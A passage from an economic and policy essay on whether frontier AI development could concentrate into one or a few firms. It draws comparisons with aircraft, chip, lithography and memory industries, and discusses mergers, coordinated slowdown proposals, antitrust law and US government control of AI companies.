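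A leader that restricts access to its model loses sales. At OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion, the estimated 13.4% jump in sales around the release of GPT-6 Astra is worth roughly $6 billion a year. A three-month delay would have cost about $1.5 billion, plus the revenue from any customers who went to Anthropic in the meantime.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further and keep future frontier models for internal use only, for safety reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources, who describe internal models far more capable than the public ones and very hard to control. Staff are also debating whether to sell narrower products or stop training stronger models. Keeping models internal would also let a developer speed up its own research while giving followers nothing new to rent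 or distil. But the developer would have to pay for the model without selling it, and would lose the outside users who find its faults.

If leaders withheld their best models, the lag between public models would also be misleading, because open models could catch up with the best model on sale while the leaders moved further ahead in private. Raschka notes that developers may have reached today's open-model scores earlier with private models.

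A company would gain much less from withholding its best model if its rivals kept selling theirs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the capabilities index in early November, and OpenAI matched it by the end of the month. If Anthropic had withheld its model, followers could have distilled OpenAI's instead, and OpenAI could have taken many of Anthropic's customers. Even if both companies withheld their models, Google would have one only slightly weaker and a very good reason to sell it.

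## What happened in other industries that needed huge amounts of capital?

AI followers usually trail the leaders by less than a year. In aircraft and chip manufacturing, where each new generation also costs billions of dollars, followers fell several years behind and most gave up. The table covers four industries that narrowed to one to three leading firms.

| Industry | Firms at the start | Firms left | Cost of a new generation | Why firms left |
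|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passenger jets | At least 6 around 1960 | 2 since 1997 | Over $10 billion for a wide-body (two-aisle) jet in 1997 | Failed bets, learning by doing, a merger |
| Leading-edge processor chips | About 25 around 2002 | 3 since 2018 | About $20 billion for a factory | Mainly cost |
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | 4 in 2000 | 1 since about 2010 | Over €6 billion in research | Failed or abandoned technical bets, a merger |
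| DRAM, the working memory of computers | About 20 in the mid-1990s | 3 with nearly all sales since 2013 | About $15 billion for a factory | Price crashes, then bankruptcies and mergers |

The number of competing firms shrank over about ten years in chip-printing machines and nearly 40 in aircraft. Only the chip-printing machine market ended with a single firm.

### Aircraft: a lead in orders became a lead in cost

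Britain's Comet began the jet age in 1952, and over the next 15 years European firms built eight more jet airliners with little commercial success, according to the National Academies. The American firm Convair repeatedly redesigned its jet to please one customer, Howard Hughes, and the project led to a $425 million write-off in 1961, AirlineRatings reports.

*Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market* (Cabral and Kretschmer, 2001) describes how Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas proposed very similar wide-body jets in 1967, although the market looked too small for both. The first aircraft would cost about $100 million to build. Because workers get faster with practice, the cost would fall by about 23% with each doubling of total output, to $15.5 million for the 150th. At a price of $16 million, a company that had built 150 would earn half a million dollars on its next aircraft, while a rival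 that had built half as many would lose about $4 million.

Lockheed became that rival. It had chosen a Rolls-Royce engine, and Rolls-Royce ran out of money while developing it. Orders fell, Lockheed cut production, and its costs rose again as experienced workers left. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) found that Lockheed sold the aircraft for less than it cost to build during almost all of its 14 years in production. Those sales lost about $2.5 billion, on top of $2.5 billion in development costs. Benkard's model suggests that staying in the market was still reasonable, because Lockheed always had some chance of lowering its costs through experience and making a profit later. Heavy losses can therefore last for many years before they force a company out.

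McDonnell Douglas declined more slowly. Its share of the industry's order backlog fell from about 19% in 1988 to 6% in 1996, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997). The FTC, the American competition authority, found that the company had invested far less than its rivals for decades and that most airlines would no longer consider its aircraft. The FTC and the European Commission both let Boeing buy it. Yet airlines had benefited from having even a weak third bidder. Of 20 airlines that had considered McDonnell Douglas before ordering from someone else, 13 told the European Commission that its bid had got them better terms. A study for Airbus found that Airbus's prices were more than 7% lower when McDonnell Douglas also bid.

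Governments did more than airlines to keep a second aircraft maker in business. European countries created Airbus in 1970 and gave it about $15 billion in launch aid, money for developing new models. The US Trade Representative's *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies* (2011) reports a ruling that this aid enabled Airbus to launch each of its models when and as it did. Airbus points to a ruling that Boeing needed American research subsidies to launch the 787 with all its new technology. Airlines were less consistent. United saved McDonnell Douglas's wide-body with an order in 1968, but mainly because Lockheed wouldn't offer the engine United wanted. In 1996 and 1997, American, Delta and Continental agreed to buy only from Boeing for 20 years.

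The subsidies eventually changed which company led. Boeing had 64% of the order backlog in 1996 and Airbus less than a third, but Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025, after two crashes grounded Boeing's 737 MAX.

### How one sale helps to win the next

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that learn by doing and compete on price for one buyer after another. A simplified version, with invented numbers, has two buyers. A firm's first aircraft costs 10 to build and its second costs 8. The two firms' aircraft differ slightly, so a firm that cuts its price by 1 raises its chance of winning a sale by 25 percentage points.

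Suppose one firm has won the first buyer. Its cost is now 8, and its rival's is still 10. If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, the leader charges 10.67 and the follower charges 11.33. The leader then has a two-in-three chance of winning the second sale.

| | Cost | Price | Chance of the second sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8 | 10.67 | 67% | 1.78 |
| Follower | 10 | 11.33 | 33% | 0.44 |

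Winning the first sale is therefore worth an extra 1.33 later. Both firms know this, so they offer the first buyer a price of 10.67 instead of the 12 they would charge if nobody learned anything.

Cabral and Riordan use "increasing dominance" to mean that the leader is more likely to win the next sale. In their full model, which has a long line of buyers, this always happens if firms care very little or very much about future profits, but there are exceptions when firms care a moderate amount.

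The follower in this example can still win, so learning alone doesn't produce a monopoly. Learning can produce one if firms must also pay to stay in business. If competing for the second buyer costs each firm 0.5, two firms with equal costs would each expect to earn 1, and both would stay. A follower that expects to earn 0.44 would leave. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) shows that a leader then has a further reason to sell aggressively, because it gains a monopoly if its rival leaves. Customers don't necessarily lose, since the survivor also has lower costs.

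*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2007) finds that if two competing firms only learn, both almost always reach the bottom of the learning curve and the leader's advantage disappears. A lead can last if firms also forget, as Lockheed did when it laid off workers. A firm that sells too little then loses know-how, while the leader cuts prices to protect its position. This happens only at moderate rates of forgetting. If firms forget very quickly, neither finds it worthwhile to build up a lead.

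### Memory: firms left during slumps

Memory makers also produce a smaller share of faulty chips as they gain experience. But most firms that left the industry did so when prices crashed. Memory factories are expensive to build but relatively cheap to run, so their owners keep producing even when prices are too low to recover the cost of construction. Every few years the industry built too many factories, and the companies with the least cash ran out of money.

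Intel, which had started as a memory company, left the DRAM business in 1985 under pressure from Japanese producers. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009. Japan's Elpida, which combined the memory businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, went bankrupt in 2012, and America's Micron bought it in 2013. That left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with about 95% of DRAM sales.

Buyers could easily use several suppliers, because industry standards make one company's memory chips largely interchangeable with another's. This helped the second and third firms find customers, though it also made the price wars worse. In the early 2000s, creditors, some of them state-owned, also rescued the company that is now SK Hynix. In early 2025, SK Hynix's lead in the fast memory that AI chips need allowed it to pass Samsung, which had led in DRAM revenue for more than 30 years. Samsung would probably have faced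 much weaker competition if the creditors had let SK Hynix fail.

### Leading-edge chips, and how Intel lost its lead

Most companies that left the frontier of processor manufacturing stayed in business. They kept making older kinds of chip and stopped paying for new generations. GlobalFoundries, for example, gave up its next generation in 2018 because it didn't expect enough customers to cover the cost.

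Rising factory costs explain only part of this. Worldwide chip sales roughly tripled between 2000 and 2024, while the cost of a leading-edge factory rose about tenfold, so relative to that fixed cost, the market shrank to about 0.3 times its earlier size. Under the free-entry formula used earlier for AI developers, this should have reduced the number of firms from 25 to about 13, but only three remained: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel. The formula leaves out the growing cost of research and assumes that all firms are equally good. In practice, customers for the fastest chips wanted the best factory, and a manufacturer that failed at one generation of chips could lose its place at the leading edge.

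Intel's failure is the clearest example. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, about three years before TSMC could make them in volume. Intel then tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step. Too many of the chips were faulty, so the generation planned for 2016 didn't reach volume production until 2019. TSMC took smaller steps and had a comparable generation on sale in 2018.

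Intel lost to TSMC despite having more revenue to reinvest: $71 billion that year, compared with TSMC's $34 billion. TSMC's advantage was that it made chips designed by other companies, including Apple's iPhone processors, which gave it a lot of practice in a market Intel had largely missed. In 2020, Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own, made by TSMC.

A dominant firm can therefore lose first place within a few years, even with twice its rival's revenue. But the market didn't become more evenly divided, since by 2025 TSMC earned about 70% of the industry's revenue from making chips for other companies.

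Chip buyers find it hard to keep a second manufacturer, because engineers have to redo much of a chip's design before another company can make it. Some pay for one anyway. Tesla, which also uses TSMC, signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in 2025. Governments have spent more. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and the American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025.

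### Why buyers paid for a monopoly in lithography

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2000 the main makers were Nikon and Canon of Japan, ASML of the Netherlands and Silicon Valley Group of the United States, which ASML bought the following year. To print finer patterns, the industry needed light of a much shorter wavelength, called extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

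ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV lithography. Nikon and Canon abandoned their own EUV efforts, and only ASML has brought an EUV machine to market. American national laboratories had done much of the early research, and the American government let ASML take part while keeping Japanese companies out. State support so helped reduce the number of suppliers, the opposite of its effect in aircraft.

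Customers also backed the leader, ASML. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together promised €1.38 billion for its research and bought 23% of its shares. They worried more about having no supplier of EUV machines than about depending on a single one. A second EUV programme would have cost billions more and might well have failed.

AI developers depend on this supply chain whether or not they compete hard with one another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and finds it lowest among AI models and higher at each step towards the raw materials. Several inputs score between 5,400 and 9,000, which is three to five times the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

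### Cars and airlines didn't end with one firm

These four industries are a biased sample because all of them narrowed. Car making also needs expensive factories and new models, and the number of American car makers collapsed after peaking at about 275 in the early twentieth century. Ford had about half of the American market in the early 1920s but lost first place to General Motors within the decade. *Industrial Concentration of the Brazilian Automobile Market* (2019) describes the industry as a concentrated oligopoly, in which a fairly small number of large companies make most of the cars. Toyota, the largest, sells only about one car in nine worldwide.

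The car industry has room for several makers, partly because buyers want different kinds of car. A factory also needs to make only a few hundred thousand cars a year to be efficient, in a world market of about 90 million, so the fixed cost, though large, is small compared with the market.

Airlines can also lease or resell their aircraft, so much of their capital isn't a sunk cost. A new airline therefore risks less by entering, and a failing one leaves behind aircraft that rivals can use. After a series of mergers between 2008 and 2013, four American airlines still share roughly 70% of domestic traffic, and none is close to a monopoly. Most countries also limit foreign ownership of their airlines, which prevents the kind of worldwide merger that created today's Boeing.

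### A model of entry and shakeout

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) tries to explain why so many industries follow the same path as American cars. In its model, small firms enter a new industry and wait for a breakthrough that lets them produce cheaply at scale. Each breakthrough comes at random, adds a large firm, and makes the market less attractive to the small firms still waiting, until the last of them leave. The number of large firms that remain depends on costs and demand, and is two or three in the main worked examples.

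The shakeout is most sudden when a breakthrough brings a very large cost advantage, because small firms then stay in the market only for the chance to become large. It ends in monopoly if the first firm to succeed can cheaply block the others. Exclusive contracts and similar tactics are therefore important, as in the web search case.

Beraja and Buera also compare large and small firms in 155 American digital and AI industries. In the median industry, roughly where machine learning falls, a firm at the 90th percentile is about 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The ratio was 33 in car making when the number of car makers peaked. They conclude that governments can wait longer before acting in AI than they could have in cars, provided they firmly commit to promoting competition if the industry becomes too concentrated.

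The data only weakly support applying this to frontier developers. They cover start-ups of every kind and group together all firms with 251 to 10,000 employees. The model also assumes that large firms never leave, so it can't account for exits like Lockheed's or Elpida's. And waiting works only if a government can still act later, when the OECD warns that concentration may be hard to reverse.

### Which likenesses hold for AI?

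| | Growth in the cost of a new generation | Time to imitate a leader | Buyers' use of a second source | Physical limits on output | State support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger jets | Perhaps fourfold in 25 years | Many years | Mixed; some signed exclusive deals | Strong; waiting lists of years | Heavy in Europe and America |
| Leading-edge chips | About tenfold in 20 years | About 4 years for China's SMIC to follow TSMC's 2018 generation | Wanted, but expensive | Strong | Heavy |
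| EUV lithography | Newest machines cost about twice as much as the previous type | No rival on sale since ASML's first in 2010 | None available | About 50 machines a year | Early research |
| Memory | About tenfold in 25 years | Months to about 2 years | Easy, thanks to standards | Strong in shortages | Rescues and subsidies |
| Frontier AI | Training costs double or triple each year | Mostly 3 to 8 months | Easy to try, but many firms rely on one model | Chips limit use; copying a model is easy | Mostly private money so far |

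Costs rise with each generation in both chip manufacturing and AI, but they rise much faster in AI. If training costs double every year, they grow tenfold in a little over three years, compared with about 20 years in chip manufacturing. AI revenue is also growing very quickly, so the number of developers won't necessarily fall faster than the number of chip makers did. But if revenue growth slows before spending growth does, AI could consolidate in a few years as much as chip manufacturing did in nearly two decades.

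The biggest difference between these industries and AI is that AI models are easier to copy. A company that wanted to copy Boeing or ASML had to learn thousands of practical skills and build a network of specialised suppliers, but one that wants to copy an AI model can rent chips and get much of the knowledge through spillovers. It can also return after missing a generation, which GlobalFoundries could not realistically do. Intel's mistake set it back years, while a failed AI model usually sets its developer back months.

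The learning curve applies only partly to AI. An aircraft maker gets better at building the same aircraft for decades, but an AI developer replaces its model within months. The OECD lists learning by doing as a feature of chip hardware, but for AI models it lists data feedback and self-improvement instead. Developers do learn from each training run, but they lose some of that knowledge when researchers leave. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can take a good deal of it along, whereas a machinist laid off by Lockheed didn't usually bring Lockheed's gains to Boeing.

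Production limits protect trailing aircraft makers from the leader, much as the chip shortage protects trailing AI developers. An airline that can't wait years for a Boeing may buy an Airbus.

Of the four industries, memory is the most like AI. Its products are easy to compare, followers catch up fairly quickly, and companies have to keep investing to stay competitive. It has had three main suppliers since 2013, and the leader has changed. Falling prices and a shortage of cash drove out most of the firms that disappeared, and they would be a more immediate danger to a loss-making AI developer than a rival's better model.

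## Could mergers, partnerships or agreements leave one developer?

Mergers removed several suppliers from the markets for aircraft and memory chips. Two frontier AI developers came closest to merging in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then approached Anthropic about combining the two companies, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic declined, and Altman was back within five days. No deal since has joined two independent frontier developers. Google merged two strong laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, but it already owned both.

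### The deals so far

| Kind of deal | Companies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Combination with a company in another business | SpaceX and xAI, February 2026 | Paid in shares, valuing SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion |
| Hiring a team and licensing its technology | Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million |
| | Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion |
| | Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion |
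| Investment by a cloud company | Microsoft in OpenAI, since 2019 | About 27% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025 |
| | Amazon in Anthropic, since 2023 | $8 billion by the end of 2024, for a minority stake |
| | Google in Anthropic, since 2023 | About 14% in early 2025, without votes or a board seat |

SpaceX built rockets and satellites but no language models, so its purchase of xAI left the number of developers unchanged and gave one of the weaker ones a richer parent. The press reported in January 2026 that SpaceX was also considering a merger with Tesla, which Elon Musk runs too. Tesla develops AI for cars and robots, so that merger wouldn't remove a frontier developer either.

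In a hiring deal, the buyer licenses a start-up's technology and recruits its founders and researchers without buying the company. Such a deal can remove a competitor. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Within weeks Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and what remained of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Character.AI largely stopped building its own large models after its deal. Windsurf, which made a code editor, was more of a customer of the frontier developers than a rival. After OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion lapsed, Google hired its chief executive and some of its researchers, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest.

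Unlike a factory, the employees a buyer gains in a deal can leave. Noam Shazeer, the main reason for Google's Character.AI deal, left Google for OpenAI.

The cloud investments are much larger and involve developers closer to the frontier. They could lead two rivals to act together if one investor held large stakes in both. Microsoft, for example, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Suppose it owns 27% of OpenAI and 1% of Anthropic (the second figure is invented). If a dollar of profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft loses 27 cents and gains one, so it still does better if OpenAI wins. An investor with equal stakes in both wouldn't care which one earned the dollar, and would do best if they stopped competing on price, but it would need enough influence over both companies to make them stop.

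### What would a merger of two leaders do to concentration?

Competition authorities often start with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If five firms have 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of a market, the index is

35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 2,650.

A merger of firms with shares a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², so the index rises by 2ab.

| Firms that merge | Rise in the index | Index afterwards |
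|---|---|---|
| 35% and 30% | 2,100 | 4,750 |
| 20% and 10% | 400 | 3,050 |
| 10% and 5% | 100 | 2,750 |

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which the Trump administration kept when it took office, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. In this example, they would presume every possible merger illegal except the one between the two smallest firms, which raises the index by exactly 100. OpenAI's share was about 34% in early 2026, so they would presume it illegal for OpenAI to buy any rival with more than about 1.5% of the market.

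The companies can try to rebut the presumption in court, for example by arguing that one of them is failing. An authority may accept a merger if one of the firms is about to fail, has little hope of reorganising and has no other possible buyer. Two leading developers would therefore find it easiest to merge during a financing crisis. Even then, OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to show that it had no other possible buyer, since Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all be interested.

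The index also does not capture most of the deals AI companies have made. SpaceX had no share of the market for language models, so buying xAI did not raise the index. Inflection's share was close to zero, although it might have become a serious competitor.

### What have the authorities done?

No American, British or EU authority has blocked any of the deals in the table. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at most of the early ones. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, even without control. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's investment was outside its powers. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held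 material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if it brings a lasting change of control, and in 2024 it found no such change at OpenAI. It regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals.

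In the United States, the FTC studied Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in AI developers for a year. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the contracts could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive information about rivals, but the FTC didn't sue. The Justice Department asked the court in the Google search case to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025.

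Truth on the Market (2024), a competition law blog, defends such partnerships as an efficient way to combine the different assets that AI models need. That is plausible for the cloud investments. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have afforded to compete with Google, so these deals have probably increased the number of frontier developers.

The authorities have been lenient towards deals that left both developers in business or removed a small one. A merger between two leaders, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would remove a large one, so we can't infer from these deals how the authorities would treat it.

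### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Under its 2018 charter, OpenAI might give up the race voluntarily. It promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project gets close to building AGI first. The reason given is concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

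*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* still cited the charter in November 2025. But the charter is a statement of intent, not a contract with any rival. OpenAI has not publicly applied the clause to anyone, even in the months when Anthropic overtook it.

OpenAI would have to accept that its rival was close to AGI, was closer than OpenAI, and could be trusted with the result. Suppose OpenAI gives both itself and Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic then meets the clause's typical trigger, but OpenAI can reply that Anthropic isn't ahead. With the two companies level on the capabilities index, the clause gives OpenAI no clear reason to stop competing. It would matter only after a rival had a clear lead, and it would then make that lead much larger by adding OpenAI's researchers and chips to the rival's.

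OpenAI would also still have to pay for the compute it has ordered, even after it stopped competing, though it could rent the capacity to the project it was helping. And an agreement between two rivals that one of them will leave the market is the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent, so the promise might need government approval to work.

Anthropic has a reason to prefer leading the industry over assisting another developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can pull the industry towards safer practices more strongly when it is ahead.

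### The call to "pace the frontier"

Developers could also agree to slow down together and remain separate companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they wanted help because a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. A three-month delay sets a developer back about 3.5 points on the capabilities index, which is more than enough to lose first place.

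On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as the parties can verify compliance.

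Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is much less than a treaty between companies, because the four men agreed publicly that development should slow but announced no common speed and no penalty for exceeding it.

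Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves. They say the coordination began with the July statement (Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

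The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, since rivals may legally do the same thing for their own reasons. An essay and three public replies are weak evidence of one, although an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that anything slowed, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's best scores rose unusually fast that autumn. Some of the new models were probably finished or nearly finished before the essay appeared, so it is hard to judge from the scores whether the companies will slow down later.

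### An exemption, and the objection to it

Amodei expected legal trouble and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies went further and asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work.

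The administration objected that leading companies would use safety to keep newcomers out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

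President Trump instead got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord on 29 September. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

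Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it is likely to challenge their plan.

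Sharing test results or agreeing on security standards would probably survive ordinary antitrust analysis. An agreement to release better models more slowly is much riskier. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected that as a reason to restrict competition. Developers who said that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument. So Miller may be right about most safety work, but Amodei may still need a waiver for an agreement to slow down.

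Amodei's November essay puts more weight on legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress set the limits, the companies wouldn't need to agree on them among themselves.

### Would joint restraint make rivals act as one?

The effect of an agreement between developers depends partly on what it limits. Suppose the leader scores 174 on a measure of capability and a follower scores 169. If both agree to gain no more than 7 points a year, the follower can stay five points behind indefinitely, which protects the leader. If they instead agree to stop at 180 until they have solved some safety problem, the follower can reach 180 too and the gap disappears. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, though the comparison fits a cap on capability better. Under either agreement, both companies survive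 and can still compete for customers, staff and chips.

They would also have a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose each company earns 3 in every period while both keep to the agreement and 1 while both race. A company that cheats earns 5 until the other notices, and then both race for good. Let w be the value a company puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. If its rival notices after k periods, keeping the agreement pays only if

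wᵏ ≥ 1/2.

If the rival notices cheating after one period, w must be at least 0.5 for the agreement to hold. The minimum rises to 0.71 if noticing takes two periods and 0.84 if it takes four. Outside evaluators who detect cheating sooner therefore make an agreement easier to keep, in addition to checking safety. Faster detection would also make a price-fixing cartel easier to sustain, which is one reason for antitrust lawyers to care about what evaluators may tell rival companies.

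The calculation assumes that the honest company can catch up once it starts racing again. If automated research gave the cheater a permanent lead, the threat to resume racing would do little to deter cheating. An agreement is therefore hardest to sustain in the situation where people most want one.

Anthropic's own restraint has been modest so far. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that agents can complete grows by about 9% in that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the delay to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 near a cliff in thick fog. A delay that small won't avert catastrophe if Häggström is right about the danger, and it won't keep the leading developers in their current order.

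A larger slowdown would help developers outside the agreement. If the leaders halved their pace to 7 points a year while an open-weight developer kept gaining 14, that developer would close the recent average gap of 8 points in about 14 months. It would probably take longer, because followers learn from the leaders and would have less to copy. Still, a slowdown by the leaders alone tends to increase the number of serious competitors. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the view that competition makes AI less risky. On that view, more competitors would be welcome, but a leader that slowed down for safety might disagree.

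The leaders could prevent this by making it harder for others to follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about attempts to distil their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This is a reasonable defence against companies that break their terms of service. Combined with an agreed speed limit and licensing rules that only large companies could meet, it would protect three or four developers from new competitors. They would still have separate owners and models, but newcomers and customers would face something much closer to a single actor.

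A speed limit set by law would put the government in that position instead. Developers would still compete, but they would all have to plan around whoever set the limit.

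## Could the United States government combine its AI companies?

The American government has already forced a leading developer to take its best model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using it or the related Mythos 5, even if they worked for American companies. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

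Combining several companies is much harder than restricting one. The table lists the forms state control could take, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Main legal power | Nearest real event | Developers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and access rules | Procurement and export-control laws | Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic, 2026 | Several |
| Licensing of new models | None yet; it would need Congress | Voluntary reviews before release, 2026 | Several |
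| Shares in companies | Existing funding laws for small deals; probably Congress for large ones | 10% stake in Intel, 2025 | Several |
| Direction of production | Defense Production Act | Threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | Several, unless one gets most of the chips |
| Joint project | Contracts, with money from Congress | Genesis Mission, 2025 | Several, unless the project takes over frontier training |
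| Outright ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation | General Motors, 2009 | One or several |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026, Lawfare reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that on 24 February officials threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to take its software. By the end of that week they had chosen the supply chain designation, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

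The courts have split over whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge also blocked Trump's ban and an order by Hegseth that military contractors stop all business with the company. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse work its contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.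 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

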